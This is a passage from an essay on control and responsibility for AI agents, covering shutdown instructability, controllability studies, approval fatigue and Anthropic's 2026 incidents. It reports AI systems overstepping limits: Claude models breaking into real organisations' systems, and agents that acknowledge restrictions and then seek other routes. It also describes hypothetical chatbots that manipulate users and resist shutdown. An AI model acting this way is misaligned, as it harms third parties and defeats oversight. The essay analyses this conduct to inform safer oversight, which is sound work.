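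Empowerment also leaves out what people want, as Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) point out in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. In their example, a person has four possible goals and three moves, and a robot decides what the person's controls will do. The robot can connect the controls to the goals, which gives the person about 3.7 bits of empowerment, or to a board of seven switches unrelated to any of the goals, which gives 9 bits. A robot that tried to maximise the person's empowerment would choose the useless board.

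An interface can also be informative but scrambled, so that people who pursue one goal get a result that suits a different one. If an agent lost the records in 0.1% of runs under A and 2% under B, Mara would still have 0.008 bits, but unless she knew about the reversal, trying to protect the records would make their loss more likely.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say that none of the information measures they compare is "the amount of control the human exerted". They get their guarantees from a different measure, by Heitzig and Potham, which starts from the probability that a person would achieve each possible goal if they pursued it. With these two instructions, Mara has a 99.9% chance of keeping the records if she wants to keep them and a 2% chance of losing them if she wants to lose them. These probabilities seem to describe her power much better than 0.008 bits does, because they show what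 she can use it for.

### Shutdown instructability

The intervention people most want to rely on is turning the system off. Carey and Everitt study this with a simple model. An AI system acts, a human decides whether to request shutdown, and the system then acts again, either shutting down or carrying on. Their running example is a future chatbot trained to keep people talking. It might talk a user out of leaving, or open a new window when the user closes the old one.

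Let *H* = 0 mean that the human requests shutdown and *S* = 0 that the system shuts down. *U* is how good the result is for the human, with 0 as a neutral level, and $U_{S=0}$ is how good it would be if the system shut down. A system is "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

1. *Obedience:* $P(S=0 \mid do(H=0)) = 1$. If the human requests shutdown, the system always shuts down.
2. *Vigilance:* $E[U \mid k] < E[U_{S=0} \mid k] \Rightarrow H=0$, where *k* is what the human knows when deciding. The human requests shutdown whenever, given that knowledge, shutting down has the better expected result. The system has to ensure this with probability 1.
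3. *Caution:* $E[U_{S=0}] \ge 0$. Shutting down does no harm on average.

The "do" in the first condition means that we imagine somebody making the request, even if nobody actually does. Without it, the condition would require only that the system never ignore a request it actually receives. A chatbot that always persuaded its users not to leave would meet that weaker condition, even if it would have ignored a request to leave.

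Obedience alone is not enough for control, because an obedient agent could still hide the reasons for stopping it. If Mara's agent reported that it was clearing a cache while it deleted the records, she would see no need to press the button. An agent that lacked caution could also make itself too harmful to stop. For example, it might move the only copy of the records into temporary memory that is erased when it stops. Even if Mara were watching closely, she would then have to let it continue, however badly it was doing everything else.

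When all three conditions hold, the human's expected result is at least neutral. Whenever stopping would be better, the vigilant human asks the system to stop, and the obedient system does. If the human doesn't ask, carrying on must be at least as good as stopping. So the overall result is at least as good as always shutting down, which caution ensures isn't harmful on average.

However, a system can benefit people without leaving them in control. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates the user into giving the wrong instruction, then does the opposite. It works out what the user really values, so it shuts down whenever it should. But if the user came to care only about being obeyed, the chatbot would still disobey. Carey and Everitt prove that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to "non-obstruction", which means that if the human's values and behaviour changed in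 any way that left them vigilant, the system would still serve them at least as well as shutting down would.

### What survives randomness

Carey and Everitt assume that the system's policy is deterministic, so that it always does the same thing when it observes the same things. Agents that sample their actions don't fit this assumption. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, therefore require shutdown only with high probability. (This matters when the request goes through the model. Cutting the power doesn't depend on what the model samples.)

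Suppose an agent obeys each request to stop 99% of the time. The chance that it obeys 200 independent requests is

$$0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$$

or 13%. To have a 99% chance of obeying all 200, it would need to obey each one with a probability of 99.995%.

It matters a lot whether the failures are independent. If they all come from one faulty connection that blocks either every request or none, the chance of a perfect record could be as high as 99%. But pressing the button again after a failure would then be pointless, whereas with independent failures a second press would work 99% of the time.

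The guarantee of benefit still holds fairly well. If the agent ignores a request with probability *e*, the expected loss is at most *e* times the chance that stopping is needed, times the average harm from not stopping. Suppose that stopping is needed in 2% of runs, the agent ignores 1% of requests, and losing the records sets work back by 40 hours. The expected loss from ignored requests is then about 29 seconds of work per run.

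Non-obstruction is more fragile. Carey and Everitt prove that it requires obedience by imagining changes in human values that make disobedience as harmful as we like, so even one failure in a billion breaks the guarantee. They conclude that only perfect obedience and vigilance would guarantee control. That is true if the guarantee must hold for every possible set of values, but few people would say that a driver lacks control of a car because the brakes fail once in a billion times. If we limit the stakes, a small chance of disobedience again causes little expected harm.

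A 99% rate measured in testing may also fall in use. Gunter and colleagues prove a limit on how fast the probability of shutdown can fall as the agent's setting starts to differ from the tested one, but the limit depends on how soon runs tend to end. In the simplest case, with one shutdown state, if the agent has a 50% chance of stopping at each step, the probability can fall at most 6 times as fast as their measure of the change grows. If the chance is 1%, the factor is about 10,000, so the theorem guarantees very little for agents that run for a long time. They concede that their bounds may be too weak to use. They also count an agent as safe if it shuts down *eventually*, so one that deleted the records and then stopped would pass.

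### Controllability in practice

Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, argue that training a model to behave well is not enough, because people also need to be able to halt, override, redirect or constrain it while it is running. They call this ability controllability and give it five properties. Control signals must take priority over the task (authority), stop the agent in time (interruptibility), and constrain it during use rather than only shape its training (runtime enforceability). They must also stay in force over many steps (persistence) and leave a record that others can inspect (auditability).

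Persistence is a useful addition to Carey and Everitt's model, which has only one request and one response. An agent might cancel the command Mara objects to and then delete the same folder a few steps later with a different command.

Li and colleagues tested controllability by giving 900 risky tasks, each with an explicit restriction or control signal, to agents built on GPT-5.2. The agents carried on despite the restriction or signal in 63% of tasks. Two kinds of add-on safeguard lowered this only to 58% and 59%. The agents often acknowledged the restriction and then looked for another way to reach the forbidden goal.

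These failure rates don't apply to an ordinary stop button, because the researchers generated the tasks with techniques for getting round a model's safety training. GPT-5.2 is also no longer a leading model. The study compared agents with and without extra safeguards, but to measure how much power the control signals gave, we would need to run the same tasks without the signals and see how much more often the agents carried on. A design passes the intervention-based test if using its controls substantially lowers the risk, and we can't tell that from the failure rate alone.

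### The supervisor who does nothing

A person can have the power to stop an agent without using that power. Suppose a colleague, Owen, is supervising Mara's agent. He sees the command to delete the records a few seconds before it takes effect, and he knows what the folder contains. His stop button works, but he is on his way to lunch and doesn't bother to press it.

Owen is in much the same position as Jack, who stood ready to take over Sam's brain, or the driving instructor with dual controls. Fischer (2012), in *The Irrelevance of Counterfactual Intervention*, adds chance to a case of this kind. A man called Black tosses a coin as Jones is about to vote for Obama. If it lands tails, Black will make Jones vote for Romney. The coin lands heads, and Jones votes for Obama through the same reasoning he would have used without Black. Fischer concludes that the mere presence of chance doesn't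 take away Jones's control.

But Fischer's cases are about the person who acts, and we want to know about the person standing by. The learner driver has guidance control without regulative control, while the idle instructor seems to have only regulative control, since the instructor could make the car go differently but isn't steering it. Owen also has regulative control over whether the deletion goes ahead, although he can only prevent it.

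Frankfurt's later work suggests that Owen might have guidance control too. *The Coast is Not Clear* (Carter, 2023) discusses Frankfurt's 1978 example of a driver who coasts downhill, happy with the car's speed and direction, and never touches the controls. Frankfurt thinks the driver still guides the car, because he "was prepared to intervene if necessary" and was able to. A supervisor who watches an agent and is content with what it does would seem to guide it in the same way.

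This can't be right as it stands, because Black would then be guiding Jones's vote. Frankfurt's 1969 paper, *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, even allows us to replace Black with a machine or natural forces, and natural forces surely don't guide anybody's vote. Di Nucci argues that Frankfurt's two positions are incompatible, since the case of Black works only if we reject Frankfurt's account of action as guidance.

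Alfred Mele objects to the coasting example more directly. If a demon would have paralysed the driver had he tried to brake, the driver is still coasting on purpose, although he couldn't have intervened. A reckless driver who has decided to keep coasting no matter what is also coasting on purpose, although he isn't prepared to intervene. Carter replies to the second case that being prepared to intervene only means being able to, since even a reckless driver might brake if he saw his family in the road. But if ability were enough, everyone in Owen's office who could reach the button would be guiding the agent.

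A better reason to say that the driver guides the car is that he set it rolling and is using the hill to get somewhere. Owen did nothing to produce the deletion. The agent would have issued the same command, with the same result, if he had been at home in bed. So he doesn't control the agent's action. He does control his own failure to stop it, because he would have pressed the button for a good enough reason and the records would then have survived. If he is responsible for the loss, it is through this omission. (Mara is closer to the driver, since she set the agent going. If she had been the one watching, she could be responsible in both ways.)

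A visitor who happened to see and understand the screen could also have pressed the button. We would blame Owen more because watching the agent was his job.

Now suppose Owen was looking at his phone and never saw the command. By the intervention-based test, he had as much power as in the first case, since pressing the button would have had the same effect. But he didn't decide to let the deletion go ahead. Any responsibility he has for it must come from his earlier decision to stop watching. Measures of power can't distinguish the two cases. How often real supervisors notice and intervene is a separate empirical question.

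### A stop button that works 40% of the time

Suppose that Owen's button works only 40% of the time. How much power it gives him depends on when we measure it:

| Intervention | Risk without it | Risk with it | Share of risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara writes B, measured before the run | 2% | 0.1% | 95% |
| Owen plans to press if he sees the command, measured before the run | 2% | 1.2% | 40% |
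| Owen presses, measured once the command appears | 100% | 60% | 40% |

Owen's power grows from 0.8 to 40 percentage points between the start of the run and the moment the command appears, but it stays at 40% as a share of the risk. This is another reason to look at the proportion as well as the number of points. It also suggests that a good instruction is more useful to the company than a bad button, even though pressing the button has a larger effect once the command appears.

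The button's 40% chance of stopping the agent could mean that each press fails at random, or that 60% of buttons of this type are disconnected and the rest always work. If the failures are random and independent, three quick presses would raise the chance of stopping the agent to 78%, but if the button is disconnected, pressing it again won't help.

The difference also affects what Owen is responsible for when he doesn't press. If his button was disconnected, he is like John on the beach, who could not have saved the child because of the sharks. We can blame Owen for not trying, since he thought the button might work, but not for the loss of the records. This is consistent with Fischer's 2012 paper. He thinks facts that play no part in causing what people do can't settle whether they are responsible at all, but he allows that they can affect what people are responsible for.

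If the button fails at random, there may be no fact about whether it would have worked had Owen pressed it. But he could still have lowered the chance of the loss from 100% to 60%, so he had some control over it, though less than with a reliable button. Similarly, a doctor who withholds a drug that saves 40% of patients can't say she had no control over a patient's death. If Owen presses the button and it fails, he has used all the control he had, and he isn't responsible for the loss by omission.

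A button's unreliability is also a poor reason not to press it. If losing the records would create 40 hours of work, pressing the button saves 16 hours on average and takes about a second.

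## What the operator must know, and how responsibility is shared

This advice assumes that Owen knows roughly how often his button works and what the records are worth. People can control an outcome and still not be to blame for it if they had no way of knowing what they were doing. *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) describes someone who flips a light switch and, through an unforeseeable combination of circumstances, electrocutes a neighbour. This person passes the counterfactual test, because the neighbour would have lived if the switch had stayed off, and the intervention-based test, because flipping it made the death far more likely. But we wouldn't blame someone who could only have expected the light to come on.

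Blame therefore has a knowledge condition as well as a control condition. In that paper's version, people are directly responsible for an action only if they are aware, or are in a position to be aware, of things like its probable consequences and the alternatives to it. Because being in a position to know is enough to meet this condition, people can't escape blame by not looking. Suppose Mara thought the records had a second copy. She has a good excuse if she had read last night's backup report and it was wrong, but not if she never checked, because looking after the server is her job.

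The same act can also fit several descriptions. By asking an agent to free some space, Mara put the only copy of the records at risk. If the false backup report excuses her, she would be responsible for the act when it is described as asking the agent to free space, but not when it is described as putting the records at risk.

It is harder to say how much she must have known about the odds. *Responsibility beyond Control* (van de Poel and Sand, 2023) quotes Fischer and Ravizza's own knowledge clause, which requires that it be reasonable to expect the person to believe that the consequence "will (or may) result" from the act. "May" is too weak by itself, since almost anything may happen. But Mara needn't have known the 2% figure either. If losing the records means 40 hours of extra work and instruction B takes five minutes longer to write, B is worth writing whenever it lowers the risk by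 more than 1 in 480. So she needs only to have been in a position to know that A, the brief instruction, was at least that much riskier. Anyone who has heard of agents deleting the wrong files is probably in that position. If the developer had told her that the risk was one in a million, A would have been a sensible choice, and the mistake would have been the developer's.

### Tracing a mistake to an earlier choice

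We sometimes blame people who lacked knowledge or control at the time, because of something they did earlier. A drunk driver may be unable to brake soon enough, but he chose to drink and then to drive. Philosophers call this tracing. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, call the result indirect blame and point out that it can fall on someone other than the person acting at the time. If you sabotage a car, you may be to blame for an accident that happens while its owner is driving.

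The tracing condition on meaningful human control requires somebody, anywhere in the chain of design or operation, to understand the system and their own responsibility for it, as Baum, Kiener and colleagues state in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026). A system can meet this condition before anything has gone wrong, whereas with the drunk driver we look back from an accident for an earlier fault. An engineer at the developer might understand the agent perfectly but know nothing about Mara's server, and it is doubtful whether that would be enough. Even if nobody met the condition, we could still trace the loss, in the drunk-driver sense, to whoever put the agent on the server.

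The philosopher Manuel Vargas objects to tracing blame back to an earlier choice, as we do with drunk drivers, because the earlier choice often gave no warning of what would follow. Everybody knows what alcohol does to driving. But suppose Mara got into the habit of writing brief instructions years ago, with a program that could only list files. The habit was harmless then, and she had no reason to expect that to change, so we can't blame her for today's carelessness by pointing to the day she formed it. Often a later choice did give some warning, such as her decision to let an agent delete things for the first time. Where there isn't one, tracing leaves us with nobody to blame, and we should probably accept that.

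In 2022, Baum and colleagues raised a similar worry about automated systems. A well-tested system can still go wrong when features of a situation combine in an unusual way, and its developers, its buyers and the agency that accredited it may all be blameless for not foreseeing that output. They conclude that indirect blame often fails. But it seems too much to ask that anyone foresee the *particular* output. The man with the candle couldn't foresee that particular fire either, and Matthias still holds him responsible. Another argument in the paper is harder to answer. Even the best system anyone could build may fail in rare cases, and its builders may then have done nothing wrong.

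### What repetition does to foresight

A 2% risk is easy to ignore once and hard to ignore when it recurs. If the runs are independent, the figures are:

| Instruction | Chance of at least one loss in 50 runs | Runs needed before a loss is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|
| A (brief) | 64% | 35 |
| B (careful) | 5% | 693 |

Somebody who schedules instruction A for 50 runs can foresee that one of them will probably destroy the records, even if they can't tell which one. "I couldn't have known" is therefore a much weaker excuse for them than for an operator who ran the agent once.

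Experience can make an operator's foresight worse, though. Of the operators who use A 50 times, 36% will never see a deletion, and many of them will conclude that the brief instruction is safe. They shouldn't, because at the usual 95% confidence level, 50 runs without a deletion rule out only risks above about 5.8%.

The 64% also depends on whether the randomness is between runs or between servers. Suppose the agent always deletes the records on one server in fifty, because of how that server's folders are arranged, and never on the others. The average risk is still 2%, but for an operator who works on one server, the chance of a loss stays at 2% however many times she repeats the job. A single clean run would then be excellent evidence that her server is safe. Unless she knows which case she is in, she can't tell how much a good record should reassure her.

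The developer sees far more runs than any operator. Like the hosting company with its 1,000 servers, it could hardly claim to be surprised by a steady number of losses. Mara might have a fair excuse for one of those losses, because she saw only one run and had no access to the others.

### Four answers to the responsibility gap

Matthias and Sparrow argued that nobody has enough control over such machines to deserve blame for what they do. One answer is that a person still exercises control by starting the machine. In *The Start Button Problem*, Calderonio (2025) imagines a car factory that runs by itself once a human has pressed a button. When a part is missing, the robots redesign the car to do without it instead of halting. Calderonio thinks the robots are only executing a program, because they cannot begin without an outside input or refuse one. The same reasoning applies to Sparrow's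 officer, who chose whether to activate the weapon and could foresee that it might make mistakes.

This argument is too broad. Everyone who starts an agent has pressed the button, so the argument gives no way to distinguish Mara from an operator who wrote B, and "it might make mistakes" is true of every machine. Calderonio concedes that full responsibility for a result nobody could foresee or control "may be too much", and claims to have narrowed the gap but not entirely closed it.

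Veluwenkamp and Hindriks deny that there is a responsibility gap to close. They define one as a case in which blame is fitting but there is no human to blame, and argue that this is incoherent:

1. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone.
2. If there is a reason to do something, it is possible to do it.
3. So if blame is fitting, it is possible to blame someone.

This is valid, but people who worry about the gap can still say it is regrettable that nobody is to blame. In a 2022 paper by Baum and colleagues, for example, an automated hiring system rejects a woman called April because of her race and gender. If nobody is responsible, she is in the same moral position as the victim of a natural disaster, and that seems wrong.

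Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's positive proposal is more useful. They think the real problem is a "control gap", which exists when an agent's actual control falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate. In practice, an agent with a control gap exposes others to unacceptable risk. A drunk driver has a control gap even if he gets home safely. A sober driver who crashes because the sun dazzled her may have none, since we accept some risk from careful driving. For a machine, the duty to close the gap falls on its "enablers", such as designers, manufacturers and regulators. They can make the machine respond better to moral reasons, give its operators more control, add safety barriers or restrict where it works.

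Somebody still has to decide which risks are acceptable. Critics objected that, on this account, a machine becomes acceptable as soon as it makes fewer mistakes than people do. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that the standard for machines may be higher, but they don't say how much higher. They also trace a machine's control gap to its enablers. This fits Mara's case badly because, if the acceptable limit lies between the risks of A and B, she created the gap herself by what she typed.

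According to van de Poel and Sand, responsibility can also come before control. They describe a resident who worries about traffic in her neighbourhood but has no power over speed limits or road works. She takes responsibility for making the streets safer anyway, and then gains the power to do it, perhaps by getting elected to the city council. This is reasonable as long as she has good reason to think she can get the control she needs. Somebody at Mara's company could take responsibility for what agents do to its data, and then get the authority to order backups and forbid careless instructions.

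This is good advice for a company before a loss occurs. But taking responsibility in this way is usually voluntary, so the gap remains if nobody does it, and someone who takes responsibility after a loss is not thereby to blame for it. Van de Poel and Sand accept that taking responsibility may sometimes be obligatory, depending on how serious the problem is, how well placed a person is to solve it, and how closely the person is connected to it. They also warn that new control can bring new risks.

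The most recent answer, from Baum and colleagues in the 2026 paper, separates answerability from blame. They argue that the principal, the person on whose behalf an agent acts, must answer for the harm it does even if the principal was not at fault. In their example, a research leader's agent handles her correspondence and keeps declining students' requests for supervision. A student who has lost out is entitled to ask why, and the leader might justify the refusals, offer an excuse or apologise. She can be blamed only if she can neither justify nor excuse them.

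David Shoemaker's theory of responsibility poses a problem for this view. It holds that people are answerable only if they had the opportunity, in the situation, to respond to the reasons against what they did. If the harm was unforeseeable, they had no such opportunity. Baum and colleagues reply with an argument from earlier work by Maximilian Kiener, a co-author of the paper. People with a duty to guard against a type of harm had an earlier opportunity to respond to the reasons against it, by taking precautions. This seems right for the research leader, but only if she could foresee the type of harm, so a weaker form of the knowledge condition still applies. The reply doesn't cover the light switch case, because nobody could have taken precautions against that harm.

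Another objection is that some victims deserve more than an answer. The 2022 paper, which shares an author with the 2026 one, holds that an explanation alone isn't enough for April, and that she should be able to resent and blame somebody. That is plausible for discrimination, but less so if Mara had written B, checked for backups and lost the records in the one run in a thousand that goes wrong. The customers would still be entitled to ask her company what happened and what it had done to prevent it, but they would have no good reason to blame her. Strict answerability suits that case better than the other three answers do. We don't need it when Mara writes A knowing the risk, because we can blame her for carelessness in the ordinary way.

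### Dividing responsibility among several people

Several people usually contribute to what an agent does. The 2026 paper says that responsibility is not a pie, so one person's share doesn't shrink when another person turns out to be responsible too. If Mara set the task carelessly and the developer shipped an agent that ignores instructions, each can owe a full answer. (The paper's account covers only a single principal, and its authors say that it would need more work to cover several.)

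To decide what each person should answer for, we can ask what they were able to know and what they had the authority to change:

| Who | Best placed to know | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | How often the agent deletes the wrong files across all its users | The agent's training, default settings and warnings |
| Deployer (Mara's company) | What losing the records would cost | Whether to use the agent, what it may delete, and whether backups exist |
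| Operator (Mara) | What is on this disk | The instruction, and when to run it |
| Reviewer (a colleague who checks commands) | The exact command the agent is about to run | Whether it runs, if a refusal is binding |

The condition in the last row matters. A chapter of *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) has a section headed "Assign responsibility only where control exists", and contrasts an effective gate with an advisory review, where the command can still run after the reviewer records a rejection. An advisory reviewer can be responsible for bad advice, but not for failing to stop the command.

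Blame can also shift to the people with authority over the operator. Suppose Mara's manager had told her to clear 40 servers before lunch. Each server needed its own careful instruction, and writing all 40 would have taken an extra 200 minutes. If she had pointed this out and the manager had insisted, most of the blame for the brief instructions would belong to the manager. If she had asked for a second copy of the records and the company had refused to pay for it, the company couldn't reasonably treat the loss as hers alone.

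In practice, the person nearest the machine tends to get the blame. When a self-driving Uber car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the human who was supposed to intervene in emergencies was, according to the 2022 paper, the most obvious but not the only candidate for blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Similarly, a person with little real control can absorb the blame for a failure and protect the reputation of the system and its makers.

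This is awkward for the 2022 paper by Baum and colleagues, which counts having an easily identified candidate for blame as an advantage of keeping a human in the decision process. But they also say that the human's presence isn't enough, and that she must have access to an explanation of what the system recommends. A reviewer who gets 300 unexplained commands an hour is easy to identify, but she lacks the knowledge and time that would make it fair to blame her.

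### The misconfigured security tests of 2026

These questions arose in a series of real incidents whose basic facts are undisputed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. The prompts described a fictional target and an environment without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, which built the tests, had noticed. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and a closer analysis in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The runs involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, with no human taking a turn.

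Anthropic did not know about the open connection, but it was in a position to know. It says both companies could have checked the connection before the tests began, watched the logs live or read the transcripts more thoroughly. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic says that it had relied largely on one layer of defence and that its monitoring work had missed evaluations, especially those run with outside firms. So we can trace its ignorance to earlier choices about what to check.

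Vargas would ask whether those choices came with any warning. Anthropic had already described milder forms of the same faults in its models: reading evidence in a way that favours carrying on, and taking harmful actions to finish a narrow task. Hacking tests also reward persistence, so it was foreseeable that a model might misuse an open connection, although Anthropic's checks before release had not shown how severe the behaviour could be. The fourth incident would have been a better warning. It took place in January, about three months before the earliest of the other three, but Anthropic didn't find it until August.

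The July review found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Somebody who had read a few hundred transcripts would not expect to find one, but a company that runs tests on this scale should expect rare failures. One test was much more dangerous than the rest and produced four of the six harmful runs. Its fictional target shared its name with a real company's web domain, and someone could have discovered the danger by looking up the name.

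One model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, and in July Anthropic cautiously took this as an encouraging sign. Anthropic later restarted the model from points in the same run, and in most of the new continuations the model went on with the attack. It may have stopped the first time by chance, just as Leo's run was harmless by chance.

Anthropic filled most of the rows in the table. It developed the models, decided to test them without their usual safeguards, and ran the tests with prompts that set no limits on where the models could search. Irregular built the test environment. The prompts seem to have mattered a great deal. When Anthropic replayed parts of one incident with a reminder of which systems were in bounds, the model stopped immediately in 90% of cases if the reminder came last, in 40% if it came three turns earlier, and never without it. Blaming whoever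 left the connection open would make that person a crumple zone, since the mistake did damage only because so many other precautions were missing. Neither company can blame the models for reasoning badly, because the tests were meant to find out what the models would do.

Anthropic wrote in July that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". The same sentence says that many factors contributed, so it is not an admission of sole fault. By the end of August, the company had asked its testing partners to verify before every test that the environment was sealed, to state what was out of bounds and to monitor runs live. This is close to what van de Poel and Sand describe, since the company took on responsibility for the whole chain and then gained more control over it.

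The organisations that the models attacked were owed an explanation, whoever was at fault. The two that Anthropic had managed to reach by its July report had not noticed the intrusions, so they could not have asked for one until Anthropic told them. In July, Anthropic said that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, which had believed they were in a simulation. In September, it revised this explanation, saying that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they had written. It has signed an agreement for METR, an AI evaluation organisation, to investigate independently, with access to transcripts and employees. It has also published the transcript of one incident, so the victims can check that part of the account themselves.

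## Approving, monitoring and stopping an agent

After its misconfigured tests, Anthropic asked its partners to monitor later runs live. Monitoring is one of three common ways to oversee an agent while it works. A company can also have a person approve each action before it happens, or use an automated reviewer, a second AI system that blocks dangerous actions or refers them to a person. Any of these would have added a check after the agent sampled a bad action and before Mara's records were lost.

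### Approving each action

With per-action approval, the software that runs the agent holds each command and shows it to a person. If the person allows the command, the software runs it. If not, the agent receives the refusal as part of its input and generates something else.

This design does well on the counterfactual test because the agent has already sampled its command when the reviewer decides. But her refusal has to prevent the harm, not just the command. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal, so a reviewer who refuses one command to delete the records may have to refuse several more. The command that runs must also be the one she approved, and *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites work showing that the two can differ.

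On the intervention-based test, the reviewer has great power once the prompt appears, because refusing eliminates the risk from that command. But before the run, adding a reviewer lowers the risk only to the extent that reviewers actually refuse dangerous commands. The variance-based test is as unhelpful here as in the cheese factory, because a reviewer who allows everything and a perfect reviewer who decides based only on the command both score zero.

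The reviewer has guidance control of what she lets through only if her decision comes from a process that could recognise the danger. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, list four things an effective overseer needs: causal power over the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and the intention to do the job properly. They hold that someone with the first three is morally responsible. They define self-control as being able to "decide for any path of action" and follow it through, and say in a footnote that they mean guidance control. This sounds more like regulative control, which Sam lacked. He is to blame even though he could not have followed through on sparing the mayor. But the stricter condition suits a reviewer, whose job is to change the outcome when necessary.

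An agent that asks for approval waits for the user's answer, so she can take as long as she likes to decide, but she often doesn't understand what she is approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes 105 of 290 reported problems partly to the way users reviewed what their agents did. In 80 of these reports, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt had given them too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises everything in the script.

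Mara's reviewer might see a command that deletes one folder. The command doesn't show that the folder holds the records or that no other copy exists, so it would look dangerous only to somebody who already knew both facts. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should show whether the user could recover from the action. A warning that the user couldn't recover would be rare enough to stand out. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled about a million actions by its customers' agents and classified only 0.8% as apparently irreversible.

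### How often people refuse

In August 2026, Anthropic made automated review the default for many users of Claude Code, its coding agent. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93% and attributed it to approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to them.

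Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all commands. To test whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the tester saw a clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary one. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers blocked 143 of these 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the automated reviewer blocked 937 (89%).

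People also blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands as the prompts accumulated, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's rate stayed flat.

People seem to catch few of the commands that the automated reviewer misses. The reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the reviewer had allowed. Those 6 were about 5% of the 116 commands that got past the reviewer. That is well below the testers' overall rate, possibly because the commands the software misses also look harmless to people.

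The company was assessing its own product, and these results support a change it wanted to make. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they were probably less careful than a developer would be with her own files. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and that may have made them more careful. Anthropic also reports a gap in real use. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. But users choose the mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

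Human reviewers did much better in an independent study. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an imaginary assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. The 34 people who had to approve or block every action blocked about 60% of those seven. Their decisions varied by action: 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport, 35% allowed the permanent deletion of an old timesheet, and 21% allowed a public post about the user's travels.

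We can't compare 60% directly with 13.6%, because buying an unrequested airport lounge pass isn't dangerous in the way a destructive command is. Yan's participants also saw only 18 prompts, all in plain language, and nothing real was at stake. But the study suggests that people can review an agent's actions with some discernment when the prompts are few and easy to understand.

### What a reviewer would have done for Mara

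We can put these rates into Mara's case as an illustration. Suppose that each kind of reviewer catches the command to delete the records as often as it caught the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test, and that the agent doesn't find another way to delete them:

| Who checks the commands | Risk with instruction A | Risk with instruction B |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2% | 0.1% |
| A person | 1.7% | 0.086% |
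| A person who has seen 50 or more prompts | 1.9% | 0.095% |
| An automated reviewer | 0.2% | 0.011% |

Having a person approve each command barely changes the risk. The automated reviewer removes most of it, but Mara would still have been safer with the careful instruction and no reviewer than with the brief instruction and the automated reviewer (0.1% against 0.22%, before rounding). The figures may overstate how much a person helps, because the test used clearly dangerous commands, and a command to delete one folder might not be clearly dangerous.

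### Whether a habit can respond to reasons

A reviewer who clicks "allow" out of habit still decides, in some sense, what the agent does. Whether she has guidance control depends on whether that habit responds to reasons.

The probabilistic test of responsiveness measures how much the danger raises the chance of a refusal. Claude Code's users refuse 3% of all permission prompts, nearly all of which are presumably for harmless commands. The testers refused 13.6% of the prompts for dangerous commands, a difference of roughly 11 percentage points. After 50 prompts, the difference was only about two points. This is a rough comparison between different groups of people, but it suggests that a tired reviewer is almost as unresponsive to danger as the indifferent agent described earlier.

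Fischer and Ravizza's theory gives a less definite answer. It requires the mechanism behind an action to recognise reasons in an understandable pattern, but the mechanism need only react to one. A reviewer who clicks without reading would surely stop if the prompt were a full-screen red warning that the company's customer records were about to disappear. If the same habit would have been operating then, it meets the requirement to react. But the warning might instead have made her deliberate, which is a different mechanism. The second description seems better, because a habit of clicking without reading can't recognise anything written in the prompt. On that view, she does not have guidance control of what she approves, and if she is responsible for it, that must be because of something she did earlier.

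She may have had a good reason to let the habit form. Suppose a run produces 100 prompts that each take 20 seconds to read properly, or about 33 minutes in total. If losing the records means 40 hours of work, the expected loss under instruction A is 48 minutes, so reading is worthwhile if it would catch at least 70% of deletions. Under instruction B, the expected loss is only 2.4 minutes, and reading every prompt would waste half an hour. A reviewer who knows this might sensibly stop reading, much as the man in the cheese factory sensibly pressed the button after every alert. Her decision to stop reading responded to reasons, even though her individual clicks don't.

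If the reviewer stopped reading out of laziness, she is easier to blame than Mara was for her old habit of writing brief instructions. Mara formed her habit where nothing could go wrong, whereas every prompt reminds the reviewer that someone thought the command might need checking. But the designer who sends her hundreds of prompts shares the blame. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. Software that learns from past approvals which actions to allow could therefore end up allowing actions that she approved only because she was tired or in a hurry.

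### Watching with a stop button

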